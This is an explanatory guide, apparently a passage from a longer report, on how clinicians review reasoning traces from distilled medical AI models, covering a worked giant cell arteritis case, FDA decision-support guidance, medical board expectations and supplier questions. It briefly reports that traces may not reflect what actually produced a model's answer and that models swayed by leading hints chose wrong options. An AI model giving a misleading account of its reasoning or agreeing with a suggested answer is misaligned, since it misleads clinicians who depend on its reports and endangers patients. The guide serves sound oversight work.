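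Following the trace would have meant a low dose of prednisone and a routine follow-up visit. The doctor instead calls a rheumatologist the same day and requests an urgent ultrasound of the arteries at the patient's temples. If the rheumatologist agrees that giant cell arteritis is likely, the patient will start a much higher dose, typically 40 to 60 mg a day, without waiting for the ultrasound. She will need closer monitoring of her blood sugar, which prednisone raises. At follow-up, the doctor will not treat relief of her symptoms as proof of the diagnosis.

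The doctor might write: "Polymyalgia rheumatica likely, given four weeks of shoulder and hip stiffness and ESR 68. Jaw pain on chewing for one week, so giant cell arteritis possible despite no headache. Discussed with rheumatology today; urgent ultrasound requested. HbA1c 8.5%, glucose plan agreed." The note can also say that the doctor consulted the software and disagreed with it ruling out giant cell arteritis.

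### When time allows only one or two checks

Two steps picked at random from a typical distilled trace would contain, on average, only about a third of its errors, so the clinician should choose which steps to check by how much harm an error in each could do.

A clinician with time for only one check should usually choose the most dangerous disease that the trace rules out or omits, and ask what evidence makes it unlikely in this patient. The second check should be the chart finding on which the treatment depends, such as kidney function before a drug that the kidneys clear, or allergies before an antibiotic. In the worked case, these two checks would have found the false exclusion and the wrong HbA1c, the two errors that affected care that day. This ranking is a judgment about risk and has not been tested.

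A clinician who has no time for even one check should not rely on the trace. The model's answer can still suggest a diagnosis to consider, but the clinician must base the decision on their own assessment and the usual emergency protocols.

### When the trace and the clinician disagree

The quickest way to resolve a disagreement with the model is to find the first step in the trace that the clinician would not have written. If that step concerns a finding, the chart or another look at the patient can settle it. If it is a general medical claim, a guideline or textbook may settle it. Sometimes the clinician accepts the facts in the trace but weighs them differently. A test that distinguishes between the two diagnoses, or the opinion of a colleague who has not seen the model's answer, is then more useful than arguing further with the model.

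A false step in a reasoning trace is a reason to ignore that step but only weak evidence against the answer, because distilled models often reach correct answers through false steps. Clinicians can make mistakes too. In the second-opinion trial, consulting GPT-4 raised doctors' scores far more often than it lowered them.

Clinicians can also reasonably accept a model's additions to the differential more readily than its exclusions. Considering an extra disease may take only a question or a blood test, while wrongly dropping one can lead to blindness. However, an addition that would lead to a risky or invasive test needs as much support as an exclusion. These rules, too, are untested.

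### Asking the model to explain again

A second request helps when the clinician can check the reply. The doctor in the worked case could ask for the line of the notes that contains the HbA1c, or for a guideline passage on headache in giant cell arteritis. If the model can't supply the line or the passage, the claim has no support yet.

Asking the model "Are you sure?" is much less useful. Its second explanation may be no more faithful than the first, and may be more persuasive without adding evidence. Small models in particular may lack the knowledge to correct themselves without an outside source.

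Suggesting an answer is even riskier. A question like "Isn't this giant cell arteritis?" works like the hints that led large models to choose wrong options, so the clinician learns almost nothing if the model agrees.

A clinician who wants another opinion from the same model should start a new session and enter only the facts of the case. If the second trace reaches the same diagnosis for different reasons, the diagnosis has modest extra support, but the clinician still needs to check both sets of reasons. If the diagnosis changes, the clinician needs more evidence about the case, which a third session will not provide.

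### What FDA guidance requires for independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) interprets these criteria. This guidance is final but not legally binding.

To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions without replacing their judgment. The fourth criterion bears on reasoning traces. The developer must intend the software to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations to diagnose or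 treat a patient.

FDA recommends that the software or its labeling give clinicians:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the medical information that the software needs, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

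FDA says software for time-critical decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. FDA also cites automation bias, which it divides into following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A false exclusion can cause this failure to act, as it nearly did in the worked case.

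One of the FDA's examples shows that a general description of the algorithm is not enough. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails the fourth criterion because clinicians can't see which information from the record it used, whether the training data resemble their patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

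These criteria determine whether a product is exempt from regulation as a device. They do not set a standard of conduct for clinicians, and software that fails them can still be sold if it meets the requirements for devices.

### Whether an inaccurate trace can serve that purpose

FDA encourages developers to show how their software's logic applied to the patient. A reasoning trace appears to do this, because it names the patient's findings and connects them to a recommendation. Even a trace with errors has one advantage over no trace, since the doctor in the worked case could see and challenge the reason for dismissing giant cell arteritis.

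Whether that is enough depends partly on what "basis" means. It could mean the medical grounds for the recommendation, such as the patient's findings and the relevant guideline. An accurate trace with sources could supply these grounds even if the model reached its answer another way. But a clinician who relies on false statements in a trace is not reviewing the recommendation independently, so an inaccurate trace can't supply the grounds by itself.

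The basis could also mean whatever actually produced the recommendation. This meaning fits FDA's complaint that clinicians could not learn which variables influenced the mammogram software's output. Then even a fully accurate trace might be inadequate, because it may leave out what led the model to its answer, as the hint tests showed.

The guidance sets no accuracy standard for machine-written reasoning. The most defensible reading is that a trace can help a clinician find what to review, but the clinician has to use the chart, the guideline and the validation data to do the review. If a supplier provides only a fluent trace, clinicians have very little to check its claims against.

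FDA may address this more directly in future. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It proposes testing the finished product instead of the underlying model alone, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by the consultancy Innolitics. The proposed tests would check whether a differential is complete and whether the software settles on a diagnosis too early. They could catch faults that a step audit misses, but Innolitics lists no test that checks each reasoning step for accuracy.

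### What medical boards expect

State medical boards license and discipline American physicians. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), does neither, as its lawyer Brad Sherman explains in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*. Its policies therefore guide the boards but do not bind physicians directly.

Under FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and should answer for any harm. They should be ready to give a rationale for following an AI recommendation and should document why they depart from one. Following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Physicians should also tell patients when and how they use AI, and be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment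 options independently.

Copying a trace into the notes is a poor way to meet these expectations. If the doctor in the worked case had pasted in step 4, the record would contain a false rationale under the doctor's name, and a board could reasonably ask why the doctor had not checked it.

The FSMB accepts that some algorithms are too complex for a physician to explain step by step. It still expects the physician to give a "reasonable interpretation" of how the AI reached its output, and of why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. Explaining how a language model reached its output is difficult to do honestly, because the trace may not reflect what led to the answer. An accurate record would list the software's stated reasons without claiming that they produced its answer, and then give the physician's own grounds, which are the part the physician can fully defend.

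Doctors' organizations dispute how much of this responsibility physicians should carry. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have urged FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because those companies are best placed to evaluate them. The American Medical Association also wants vendors to carry the liability, according to Loading Dose AI's *Ten AI uses in anesthesia. Two are ready for cautious use* (2026). The argument is persuasive for distilled models because even a clinician who checks a model's claims can't find out how the developer filtered the training traces.

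FSMB is also revisiting the subject through a workgroup, formed in May 2026, that will draft recommendations or model guidelines for state medical boards (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The group will focus on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. Until the boards adopt something different, a physician should assume that a wrong step in a trace does not excuse a wrong decision.

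### Questions for suppliers

Hospitals can get information that individual clinicians can't. FSMB recommends that organizations choosing AI tools give physicians performance reports on them and review the tools regularly. Before buying a model that displays its reasoning, a hospital should ask:

1. Did the developer train the model, or any model merged into it, on another model's output? Which model was the teacher, and was the teacher itself distilled?
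2. How did the developer filter the teacher's traces? Did anyone check individual steps, and did the teacher see the right answer before writing any of them?
3. Has anyone audited the reasoning step by step, in the version on sale? What were the error rates before and after distillation, who labelled the steps, and how many did they leave unlabelled?
4. Did the audit count omitted diagnoses and dangerous errors separately, and did its cases resemble this hospital's patients?
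5. Do clinicians see the original trace or a summary, and does the software mark missing chart data?
6. Can clinicians open the source behind each claim and see its date?
7. Will the supplier announce every change to the model, and repeat the audit afterward?
8. Does FDA regulate the product as a device? If not, how does it meet the criterion on independent review?
9. Who pays if an error in the software harms a patient?

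The question about the teacher's own training matters because developers often train one model on another's traces, which can pass on false steps. Jiang and colleagues recommend that when a distilled medical model shows its reasoning, its developers publish a small audit of that reasoning alongside the accuracy figures. A supplier's MedQA score doesn't answer the question about the audit, because it measures only whether the model's final answers are correct.

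Some suppliers build on open models and may not know how the original developer trained them. In that case, the hospital should check the underlying model's technical report. The reports for MedGemma and MedPsy, for example, both disclose the use of a teacher model. If the supplier can't say whether the model was distilled, the hospital should assume it was and audit the traces itself. Models that were never distilled also need an audit, because large general models, too, rule out diseases for bad reasons.
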